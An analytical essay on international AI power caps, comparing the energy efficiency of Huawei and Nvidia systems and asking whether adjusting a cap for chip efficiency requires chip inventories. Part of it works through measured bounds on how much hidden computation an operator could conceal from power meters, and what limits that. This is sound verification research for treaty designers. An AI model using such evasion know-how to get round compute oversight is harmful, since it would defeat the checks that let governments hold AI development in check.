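# Whether efficiency-adjusted power caps on AI need chip inventories

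## What a power cap limits and why chip efficiency matters

A power cap on artificial intelligence limits how many megawatts of electricity a country's AI data centers may draw. It is an indirect way to limit computing, meaning the number of arithmetic operations those data centers can do each second. However, the amount of computing per megawatt depends on the chips. Systems from the Chinese company Huawei do less computation per watt than systems from the American company Nvidia, so an equal cap in megawatts would leave the United States with more computing than China. The obvious fix is to multiply each side's megawatts by the efficiency of its chips. But somebody would then have to know which chips each side runs, so it is fair to ask why a treaty should limit electricity instead of counting the chips.

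Limits on computing are mostly meant to gain time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) says the aim is to let society adapt to new risks, to let safety research catch up, and above all to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can oversee them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the usual three reasons why computing is convenient to limit: large training runs need conspicuous buildings that use a lot of power, governments can use export controls to deny a rival the best chips, and engineers can count operations. Data and algorithms have none of these properties to the same degree.

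Rivals need to see that a limit binds both sides. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state may refuse to hold back if it cannot trust others to do the same, because restraining itself alone could put it at a strategic disadvantage. Wagman (2026) makes the same point about trust in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Equality matters too. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign a deal that fixes it permanently in second place. An unadjusted power cap could do that even if its terms looked equal.

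No such deal is close. When leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Beijing rejected the idea and President Trump indicated no interest, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Trump and Xi Jinping's summit later that month produced a plan for a channel on AI incidents and a dialogue in November, but no major breakthrough, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. As of November 17, the talks had not yet begun, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel.

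### Why electricity

Much of the appeal of a power cap is that utilities already meter large customers. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection of AI computing. An inspector can read a meter at the grid connection without entering the building or getting near the models, code and customer data that companies and governments guard. Large sites are also hard to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment.

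Koopmanschap and Barten cite two figures that suggest how much work a power cap might save. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts worldwide between 335 and 1,325, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Reading even a few thousand meters is far less work than tracking 20 million chips, most of which are in locked rooms.

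Some of the largest new sites will not take their power from a utility. The research group Epoch AI, which follows the construction of OpenAI's Stargate data centers by satellite, describes a site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that will run on two natural gas microgrids and reach a projected 2.2 gigawatts. A treaty would need its own meters there, or measurements of the gas. A large load also does not prove that a building runs AI. Ansari notes that climate simulation or financial modelling can look much the same from outside, and that no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. This matters less at a site declared as an AI data center, where every megawatt can be counted, than in the search for undeclared sites that run AI chips, which is the subject of *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026).

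Power has so far played a minor part in draft agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and their verification. Four of them set numerical thresholds, using operations, operations per second or a number of Nvidia H100 chips rather than megawatts. Five of the eight do include monitoring of power consumption to find hidden facilities.

The closest thing to a published power cap is in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on Albert Wenger's blog, Continuations, from the months before Xi's visit to Washington. It proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers each may build. It argues that self-improving AI systems would need enormous additions of capacity, so even a "coarse but verifiable" limit would cause real delay. The post does not adjust the cap for chip efficiency, but it supplements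 the cap with accounting for processors and memory and with on-site inspections, modeled on nuclear safeguards.

An efficiency-adjusted power cap limits power multiplied by a factor for chip efficiency. No published draft appears to contain one, so the rule below is a working model, the simplest version that would do what its supporters want.

### From megawatts to computing

Engineers measure AI computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up a neural network's calculations. A petaFLOP/s is a million billion of these operations per second. A chip's speed depends on the number format, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. A comparison between chips therefore has to use the same format for every chip and state which one.

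Computing speed is often measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, 989 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

The relevant electrical measure is IT load, the power drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. A site might draw 12 megawatts in total and have an IT load of 10. A treaty would have to either require separate metering of the computing equipment or set a ratio between total power and IT load. Either way, the efficiency figure would have to be based on power measured at the same point as the meter.

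Performance per watt links the two sides. It is computing speed divided by the power drawn, here in petaFLOP/s per kilowatt at a stated number format. Turned around, it gives the basic relation:

computing speed = power × performance per watt

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt each. That works out to about 0.99 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, or about 9,900 petaFLOP/s for a 10-megawatt site of H100s. At full rated speed, such a site would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so a month is more realistic. A power cap therefore limits the pace of computing, but a developer can still do a very large training run under a modest cap by taking longer.

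The amount of computing a power cap allows depends heavily on the chips used. Epoch AI projects that the 2.2-gigawatt New Mexico site will hold 4.6 million H100-equivalents when it is complete in late 2028. That is about 2.1 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt, twice the figure for the H100, and the hardware is more efficient still if the 2.2 gigawatts include cooling. An operator who replaced H100s with hardware of that kind could double its computing without drawing more power. A cap in megawatts therefore allows more computing over time, even if both countries buy from the same supplier, so somebody has to keep the efficiency figures up to date.

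The conversion factor is the performance per watt that a treaty assumes when it converts a power reading into an amount of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country's chips have a factor of 2 teraFLOP/s per watt and the other's have a factor of 1. A cap of one gigawatt then allows the first country 2 million petaFLOP/s and the second only 1 million. To make them equal, the treaty would have to allow the second country two gigawatts. Each government therefore gains if the other believes its chips are less efficient than they are, because a lower factor brings a larger allowance of electricity. This incentive makes an operator's statements about its own chips less reliable.

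### The rule for sites with mixed chips

Few countries run a single model of chip, and many sites hold several generations side by side. For such a fleet the adjusted rule is a sum over every site and every chip model:

Σ (over sites s) Σ (over models m) P(s,m) × k(m) ≤ C

Here P(s,m) is the IT load at site s that goes to chips of model m and their share of the servers and networking, k(m) is the conversion factor for that model, and C is the ceiling on the country's computing, in petaFLOP/s. Dividing C by 0.989 converts it to H100-equivalents.

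P(s,m) is the difficult term because the rule requires a site's power split by chip model, and a meter gives only the total, P(s). Take a site with an IT load of 100 megawatts and two kinds of chip, with factors of 1 and 2 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt. The site can do 100,000 petaFLOP/s if all the power goes to the less efficient kind, 200,000 if it all goes to the more efficient kind, and 150,000 if it is split evenly. The meter reads 100 megawatts in all three cases. The total therefore gives only a range for computing capacity, from the power times the lowest factor to the power times the highest, and the range widens as the gap between the factors grows.

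The rule needs each model's share of the power, but an operator is more likely to report its share of the chips. For example, a 90-megawatt site might have 30,000 older chips that draw one kilowatt each and 30,000 newer ones that draw two, with the same factors of 1 and 2 as before. Averaging by number of chips gives a factor of 1.5, but the newer chips use two thirds of the electricity, so the correct average is 1.67. The mistake would understate the site's computing capacity by 15,000 petaFLOP/s out of 150,000. An inspector can avoid it by also knowing how much power each model draws in use.

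Because the ceiling applies to the whole country, an overestimate at one site can cancel an underestimate at another. The sum equals the country's total IT load multiplied by one average factor, weighted by power. That average is the only information about the chips that the rule requires. An inventory of every chip in every building is one way to calculate it, and the dispute is mostly about whether an inventory is the only trustworthy way.

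### Three claims inside one objection

The objection that an adjusted power cap "collapses" into a chip count can mean three things, and they are not equally strong.

The information claim, that the adjustment needs some information about chips, is hard to dispute. Converting a power reading into an amount of computing requires a conversion factor, which depends on the hardware. Even to choose a single factor for every site in a country, negotiators would need to know roughly what hardware that country runs. The technical literature also tends to reason from chips to power. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power draw of an AI workload as an unsolved research problem, and they take the specifications of the computing cluster as given.

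The inventory claim, which is much stronger, is that the adjustment needs a full chip inventory, a record of how many chips of each model every site holds. This does not follow from the information claim. Negotiators might settle for a fleet average, a single factor for all of a country's AI data centers, based on chipmakers' production and sales. They might ask each operator for a declared chip mix, a statement of the share of each model at the site, and check it against a random sample of racks. The power signal itself might also reveal something about the chips. Whether the adjustment needs a full inventory therefore depends on how closely these methods can estimate the chip mix, how much real chips differ in efficiency, and how much error the parties will accept. At the 100-megawatt site with an even split, an error of ten percentage points in the power shares shifts the result by 10,000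 petaFLOP/s, or about 7 percent. If the two kinds of chip differed in efficiency by a factor of four instead of two, the same error would shift the result by 12 percent.

Power readings are still useful when a full chip inventory exists, even though computing capacity can be calculated from the inventory alone by multiplying the number of chips of each model by their rated speed. AI Frontiers comes close to treating power readings as redundant, proposing that auditors compare chipmakers' production and sales records with declared computing and look at electricity use and satellite images as an additional precaution. That precaution can catch a false list. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s and nothing else, the IT load should be around 10 megawatts, so a reading of 25 megawatts means that the building contains something not on the list. Baker and colleagues would also use power meters at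 known sites to estimate how much computing a data center did in total, so that inspectors can check whether the operator's declared workloads account for all of it. An inventory can't provide that estimate because it covers the chips a state owns, while a power reading covers those it has switched on. A government with a warehouse full of unplugged chips could therefore exceed a ceiling on chips and still be within its power cap.

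## Huawei CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia GB200 NVL72: how large the correction is

A power cap applies to whole systems rather than chips alone, because a meter also records the power used by network switches, ordinary processors and fans. The best-known comparison of whole systems, from 2025, is between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Both companies now have newer products, but this pair is still a good worked example.

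CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for network switches. The GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 36 conventional processors. Each Ascend chip is only about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei uses five times as many (Patel, Nishball and Xie 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). The Huawei system as a whole is therefore faster, at about 300 petaFLOP/s against 180. Both speeds are for BF16, a 16-bit number format, and are "dense", meaning that the chip performs every operation instead of skipping zeros.

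The extra speed costs a lot of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the power estimates of SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published the article by Patel and colleagues: 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix and 145 for the Nvidia rack, networking included. That gives the following performance per watt:

CloudMatrix 384: 300 ÷ 559 = 0.54 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt

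GB200 NVL72: 180 ÷ 145 = 1.24 petaFLOP/s per kilowatt

Nvidia's system does 2.3 times as much computing per kilowatt as Huawei's. With its share of the surrounding equipment, an Ascend 910C draws 1.46 kilowatts, about 72 percent of the 2.01 kilowatts for a Blackwell chip, but does only 31 percent as much computing. The main cause is probably Huawei's older manufacturing technology. The network probably widens the gap, since CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, while Nvidia uses copper cables inside the rack.

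Patel and colleagues give two other efficiency ratios, 2.6 in their article's subtitle and 2.5 in its text, which also puts the power of CloudMatrix at 4.1 times that of the Nvidia rack. The speeds are not in dispute, so the difference probably comes from the power estimate for the Nvidia rack. If CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, a power ratio of 4.1 implies 136 kilowatts for the rack, and an efficiency ratio of 2.6 implies about 129. Either could be right. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 1.87 kilowatts per chip with everything included, or 135 per rack, and Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give a range of 120 to 140 for racks of this generation. Across that range, the efficiency ratio runs from 2.4 to 2.8.

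### A site with 100 megawatts

A data center with an IT load of 100 megawatts could run about 179 CloudMatrix systems, with 69,000 Ascend chips and a combined speed of 54 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s). The same power could run about 690 NVL72 racks, with 50,000 Blackwell chips and a combined speed of 124 exaFLOP/s. In H100-equivalents, the CloudMatrix total is 54,000 and the NVL72 total is 125,000.

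To give both sides equal computing, a treaty would have to allow Huawei hardware 231 megawatts for every 100 megawatts of Nvidia hardware. With a ratio of 2.6, the allowance would be 260 megawatts. Even with the same hardware, then, a 16-kilowatt disagreement about what one Nvidia rack draws changes the Huawei allowance by 29 megawatts.

The extra allowance helps a country only if it has enough chips to use it. Using 231 megawatts for CloudMatrix systems takes about 159,000 Ascend chips, a fifth of the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in 2025. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips, not power. If so, an adjusted cap would look generous and might not restrict China at all for some time.

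The figure of 1.87 kilowatts per Blackwell chip includes a share of the cooling, so it would have to be corrected before use with a meter on the IT load. Rated power can also mislead. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 per chip, but *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that jobs run at about 80 percent of that rating, or roughly one kilowatt per chip. An inspector who divided a meter reading of 100 megawatts by the rated figure would conclude that the site was running 78,000 H100s, when the real number was close to 100,000.

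Whether the cap applies to average or peak power also matters. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia described a way to smooth a rack's power draw that cuts the peak by 13 percent during training. Nvidia expects this and other measures together to allow up to 40 percent more chips within the same provisioned power, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). An operator could use that headroom to add computing under a cap on peak power, but would have much less to gain under a cap on average power.

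### Shorter numbers and faster memory

The ratio of 2.3 holds only for 16-bit arithmetic. Each Blackwell chip in the GB200 does 2.5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 5 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 10 in the 4-bit format FP4. A full rack therefore reaches 360 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 720 in FP4. The Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, as Epoch AI notes. If an American developer uses FP8 and a Chinese developer has to use 16-bit arithmetic, the Nvidia rack does 4.6 times as many operations per kilowatt as the CloudMatrix, or 9.3 times as many if the American developer uses FP4.

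That comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because an operation on shorter numbers is less precise and the Ascend chip has an 8-bit mode of its own. That mode uses integers instead of floating-point numbers, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's own paper on the system, reports good results with it. Negotiators would have to decide whether an 8-bit integer operation counts the same as an 8-bit floating-point one, and both sides would have a stake in the answer.

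Data sheets can overstate a chip's usable speed by a factor of two even when the number format is clear. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* quotes the data sheet's 1,440 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for the GB200 NVL72, which is twice the dense speed. The higher figure applies only with "structured sparsity", in which half of the values are zeros in a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. Chu and colleagues write that programmers basically ignored this feature because it made models less accurate. If a treaty took its conversion factors from data sheets without requiring dense speeds, it could count Nvidia computing capacity that hardly anyone uses.

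Memory speed also limits AI systems. It often matters more than arithmetic speed when a language model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again. By the SemiAnalysis estimates, CloudMatrix systems would need 181 megawatts to match the memory bandwidth of 100 megawatts of Nvidia racks. An allowance of 231 megawatts, calculated to equalize arithmetic, would therefore give Huawei hardware an advantage in serving models to users whenever memory was the limit. The fair correction depends partly on whether the treaty is meant mainly to limit training new models or running very many copies of existing ones.

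### Rated speed and useful output

A chip never reaches its rated speed over a whole workload, which may be a reason to base the conversion factor on the speed each system achieves. The evidence on Huawei's achieved speed is mixed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that one of the two pieces of silicon in an Ascend 910C reached 77 to 83 percent of its rated speed on 8-bit matrix multiplications. These tests measured single operations under good conditions, so they are weak evidence of how efficient a full training run would be.

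For complete workloads, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further behind Nvidia's than their specifications suggest, mainly because Huawei's software is much less mature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei has published contrary evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, Huawei's paper reports that for each teraFLOP/s of rated speed, CloudMatrix processes 4.45 tokens (words or parts of words) per second when it reads a prompt and 1.29 when it writes an answer. Huawei says that this beats SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, on Nvidia chips. If so, the gap in useful output would be smaller than 2.3 for that task. However, a Huawei scientist said that the company published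 the paper to build confidence in Chinese chips, so its results should be treated with some caution. Epoch AI and Huawei could also both be right, since training a new model is a harder test of software than serving a finished one.

Achieved speed changes quickly even when the hardware stays the same. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found that better software alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200 chips on one new model from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in six weeks. Achieved speed also depends on how fast each user wants answers. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reported early results in which Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300, at moderate speeds and about four times as many at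 200 tokens per second per user.

Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* acknowledges that "any single number only tells part of the story". It also advertises the GB300 as up to 25 times as efficient as the H100's generation when running one AI model. By rated 16-bit speed per watt, the GB300 is only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as efficient as the H100. The two figures measure different things, and a government could cite whichever suited it.

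Rated dense speed is probably the better basis for a treaty. A chip's design determines it, anyone can look it up, and faster software does not change it. Its drawbacks are that a country gets no compensation for poor software, and that better software lets both sides do more under the same cap.

### Why the vendor's name is not enough

Even if the parties agree to use rated dense speed at 16 bits, they cannot assign one factor to Nvidia and another to Huawei, because efficiency varies a great deal among each company's products.

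An H100 server needs between 1.0 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, depending on whether one uses actual or rated power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* puts a liquid-cooled server with four GB200 chips at 0.66 kilowatts. An air-cooled server with eight B200 chips, also from the Blackwell generation, needs about 0.79. A site described only as running 100 megawatts of Nvidia servers could therefore have anywhere from 78,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents.

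This changes the correction for Huawei as well. CloudMatrix needs 1.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. That is only 1.4 times the rated power of H100 servers, so China would need 144 megawatts to match the computing of every 100 megawatts of those servers, rather than 231. The adjustment for China would therefore be much smaller if the United States still had many old chips than if it had replaced them all.

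The gap is wider for products on sale in late 2026. Nvidia rates the Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, at 288 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,260 in FP8. Huawei rates one 64-chip cabinet of its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which uses the Ascend 950DT, at 31.1 and 58.8 petaFLOP/s. Huawei also sells the same chip in the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled eight-chip server. The table below shows kilowatts per H100-equivalent for each system, where lower is more efficient. The 8-bit column uses the H100's FP8 speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s as its baseline.

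| System | Power (kW) | 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | kW per H100-equivalent, 16-bit | kW per H100-equivalent, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server, 8 chips | 10.2 | 7.9 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (2025 pair) | 559 | 300 | 1.84 | no native FP8 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (2025 pair) | 145 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 153 | 180 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 (late 2026) | 180–220 | 288 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.28–0.35 |
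| Huawei Atlas 950, one cabinet (late 2026) | about 100 | 31.1 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Atlas 650E server, 8 chips (late 2026) | 14.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The power figures differ in what they measure. SemiAnalysis lists 2.12 kilowatts per chip for the GB300, including a share of the cooling, which makes that rack look slightly less efficient than it is. The range for Vera Rubin, from Chu and colleagues, reflects two power settings for the same chip, because a chip's energy per operation varies with its power setting. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site, with 40,000 chips and 160 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, agrees with the lower end. Huawei's 100 kilowatts may be the cabinet's maximum draw, in which case typical use is lower. But the figure leaves out the network. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* reports that the full system has 32 communication cabinets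 alongside its 128 compute cabinets.

### A widening gap

Even allowing generously for these uncertainties, the gap is widening. At 16 bits, the ratio of computing per kilowatt between the newest large systems is 4.2 to 5.1, up from 2.3 for the 2025 pair. It is about 10 to 12 in FP8 and about the same in FP4. Matching the computing of 100 megawatts of Vera Rubin racks would now take 420 to 510 megawatts of Atlas 950 cabinets at 16 bits, and more than a gigawatt at the top of the FP8 range. The gap in memory bandwidth per kilowatt has grown less, from 1.8 to between 2.5 and 3.

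Part of the change comes from Nvidia's progress, which the company has concentrated on the shorter number formats. Chu and colleagues calculate that a Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200's Blackwell chip in FP8 and FP4 but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. Nvidia chose this focus because it expects most training and use of models to move to the shorter formats. If that expectation is right, a treaty that counts only 16-bit operations will increasingly underestimate what Nvidia hardware can do.

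At 16 bits, Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950DT, is less efficient than its old one, the 910C. A 950DT in an Atlas cabinet draws about 1.56 kilowatts with its share of the other equipment, slightly more than a 910C in CloudMatrix, and its 16-bit speed is 38 percent lower. Judging from Epoch AI's account of the design, this is probably because Huawei made the new processors smaller so that fewer would have defects. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The 950DT does support the shorter FP8 and FP4 formats, and in FP4 an Atlas cabinet does about twice as many operations per kilowatt as CloudMatrix does at 16 bits, so developers who can use short formats can still gain efficiency from the new chip.

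Epoch AI expects the gap in rated speed per chip to grow from about 7 times now to 17.5 times in 2027. The gap per kilowatt should grow more slowly, because Nvidia's faster chips also draw more power. Still, a conversion factor that negotiators fixed in 2025 would already be badly wrong, to China's disadvantage, because it would allow 231 megawatts where the newest systems need at least 420.

### What a Chinese site contains

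Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 14 percent more than CloudMatrix's specifications suggest. The estimate relies on satellite images of cooling equipment and on assumptions about the chips' efficiency, so it is not an independent measurement of that efficiency.

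Huawei is also constructing a building there for Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI expects the building to open in early 2028. It projects that the building will add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kilowatts for each. Together with another building due to open sooner, this would bring the campus to 351 megawatts and 141,000 H100-equivalents. The campus would have the same owner, vendor and address as before, but an inspector who kept using today's factor of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent would credit it with 167,000 H100-equivalents, 19 percent too many.

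Most of the error would disappear if the inspector knew which generation of hardware each building used. This requires much less information than an inventory of every chip, and outsiders have been able to infer the generations at Horinger from public reports and construction dates. The method works because each building seems to hold mostly one kind of hardware.

It may be harder to tell which chips other Chinese sites use. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own AI chips, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Even the Ascend chips that Huawei is making in 2026 come in three models. Epoch AI estimates that about half are the 950PR, which uses slower memory, and the rest are 910Cs and 950DTs.

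A modest share of more efficient chips can add a lot of computing power. If an operator declares the 100-megawatt site to be all CloudMatrix but a fifth of the power goes to GB200 racks, the site has 68 exaFLOP/s instead of 54, or 26 percent more than declared, at the same meter reading.

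## Power-meter experiments: what a reading reveals about chips and computation

A meter that takes frequent readings shows a site's total power and how it changes from second to second, and a chip's power depends on what it is doing. If an inspector could infer the computation, or even the chips, from these readings, an adjusted power cap would need neither declarations nor an inventory. Researchers have tested parts of this idea since 2025. Their results are discouraging for measuring the amount of computation and better for recognizing AI training, but there is almost no evidence on identifying chips.

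### One reading, many workloads

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), asked how much computation an operator could hide from an inspector who has a perfectly trustworthy meter. They start from a simple equation for a chip's power:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power a chip draws whether or not it computes, for example through leakage current. The inspector sees only the total power. Suppose one chip does 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), and another does 200 trillion at 1 picojoule. Both draw 200 watts above their overhead, so the inspector cannot tell them apart with the meter.

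The energy a chip uses per operation varies, so an inspector can't simply divide the measured energy by a fixed figure to get the number of operations. Energy per operation depends on the number format, because shorter numbers use less circuitry, and on the data, because transistors use energy when they switch and multiplying zeros switches very few of them. Fetching data from distant memory takes extra energy, and so does running at a higher supply voltage, which usually comes with a faster clock. The operator controls all of these factors, and a meter outside the chip shows none of them.

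Tracking the reading over time does not help much in determining how much computation took place. If the energy per operation can vary freely from moment to moment, only the total energy limits the amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it varies less freely in real chips, so a better model of the hardware could probably extract more information from the same recording.

### How much computation an operator could hide

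The study expresses the uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the reading, divided by the most the machine could do in the same time in the declared number format. A β of 0 means there could be no hidden work, and a β of 1 means there could be as much as the machine can do at full speed in that format. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. The chip in the study, Nvidia's A100 from 2020, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

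The calculation assumes that the declared work really ran. The inspector has to accept any energy total that this work could honestly explain, up to the most expensive way of doing it. If the operator in fact did it cheaply, the difference is available for something else. That gives an energy limit:

energy limit = (h × (r_high − r_low) + w) ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could take, and r_hidden is the least energy that one extra, undeclared operation could take. The uncertainty about the overhead, divided by the machine's peak speed to convert it to energy per operation, is w.

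Hidden work also needs time on the machine. Declared work occupies at least the share h, which gives a capacity limit:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

where γ is the speed of the hidden work's format relative to the declared one, or 2 for 8-bit work on an A100 declared to be running at 16 bits. β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work provides more energy to hide behind but leaves less of the machine free, so the worst case for the inspector is a partly busy machine.

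### The A100 measurements

The researchers got numbers for these formulas by measuring the energy of a standard matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 picojoules for 8-bit multiplication of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit multiplication of data chosen to switch as many transistors as possible. The format accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the data for a factor of 1.9, while the memory location changed the result by only 4 percent. The researchers' computing provider did not let them fix the clock speed, so they estimated the effect of voltage from physics, as a factor of about 1.5.

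Confirming the number format removes most of this range. Within the 16-bit format FP16, energy per operation still varied twofold, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The overhead ranged from 63 to 96 watts depending on what the chip had just been doing. Allowing for meter error widened this 33-watt gap to 41 watts, or 0.13 picojoules per operation at peak speed. An extra hidden operation used at least 0.51 picojoules.

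With these values, the two limits are equal when the declared work uses 42 percent of the machine. The energy limit is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51 and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, both about 1.16. So an inspector who knows the chip, trusts the meter and has confirmed the declared work still cannot rule out that the machine did more undeclared work than its entire 16-bit capacity.

That figure is pessimistic. It assumes that everything the inspector cannot see favors the operator at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also uses published peak speeds, and the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached would give 0.91 instead. The researchers therefore also tested real evading runs on an A100, and the best of these hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity while passing the energy check. The worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too large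 for a treaty that limits training runs.

### What it takes to lower the bound

The inspector can do better with more information. The steps below are cumulative, so each keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector adds | β, worst case | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | The meter is trustworthy and the declared work really ran |
| Reruns the declared work on other chips | 0.34 | The chip's clock speed is known, and the two machines differ by no more than 0.05 picojoules per operation |
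| Assumes that hidden work costs as much as real AI computation | 0.071 | Hidden work resembles the two model layers that the researchers tested |
| Rules out the low overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 | The chip is busy throughout |

Rerunning the work shows the inspector how much energy it should have used. This narrows the range of honest explanations for a reading to the difference between the inspector's machine and the operator's. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3 percent, which would give a β of 0.29 to 0.32, and the researchers allowed slightly more. They calculated that β would be about 0.54 if the inspector's hardware came from another vendor and differed by 0.2 picojoules. That difference is an assumption, since they tested no other vendor's chips, but an American inspector with Nvidia hardware would face this situation at a site full of Ascend chips. The obvious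 way to avoid the mismatch is for the inspector to get some Ascend chips.

All of this requires knowing the chip's clock speed. If the operator could have run the chip at a different clock speed and voltage, the energy per operation is again uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and β stays near 1. The chip records its clock speed, but through software that the operator controls. An antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed from outside, but nobody has a method ready to deploy.

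The large drop to 0.071 comes from assuming that the cheater's hidden operations use as much energy as those in a real language model. In the laboratory, the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications of zeros, which produce nothing useful. When the researchers ran layers from a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much, so the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many operations. They do not claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. A milder assumption, that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers as a frontier training run probably would, lowers β from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the inspector also reruns the declared work.

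I would not read 0.059 as what an inspector could achieve at a real site. All the measurements come from one chip model's built-in energy counter. A meter on the power feed would also pick up conversion losses and cooling, which add uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole data center, where the operator can also choose which of thousands of chips do the declared work.

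### Why this matters less for a power cap

β describes how many operations took place on a machine whose chip model the inspector already knows. It is bad news for a treaty that limits training runs or the total number of operations in a year. A power cap is less exposed, because it charges a site for its electricity whatever the work. If an operator hides a training run on a declared machine, the meter has already counted the electricity, and the conversion factor has already charged for it at the chip's rated efficiency. The main exception is the number format. A factor based on 16-bit speed undercounts 8-bit work whether or not the operator hides it.

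By the same reasoning, a low β would not solve the cap's problem. Every step in the table starts from the rated speed and measured energy costs of an A100, so inspectors could use the table only if they already knew the chip model, which is what they need to find out.

The A100 results also make it harder to identify a chip by its energy per operation. By their specifications, CloudMatrix uses 1.86 picojoules per 16-bit operation and the GB200 NVL72 uses 0.81, a ratio of 2.3. Energy per operation varied almost as much, by a factor of two, within a single A100 in a single format. If Ascend and Blackwell chips vary about as much as the A100, an inspector who knew the energy used and the number of operations performed at a site could still confuse the two chips.

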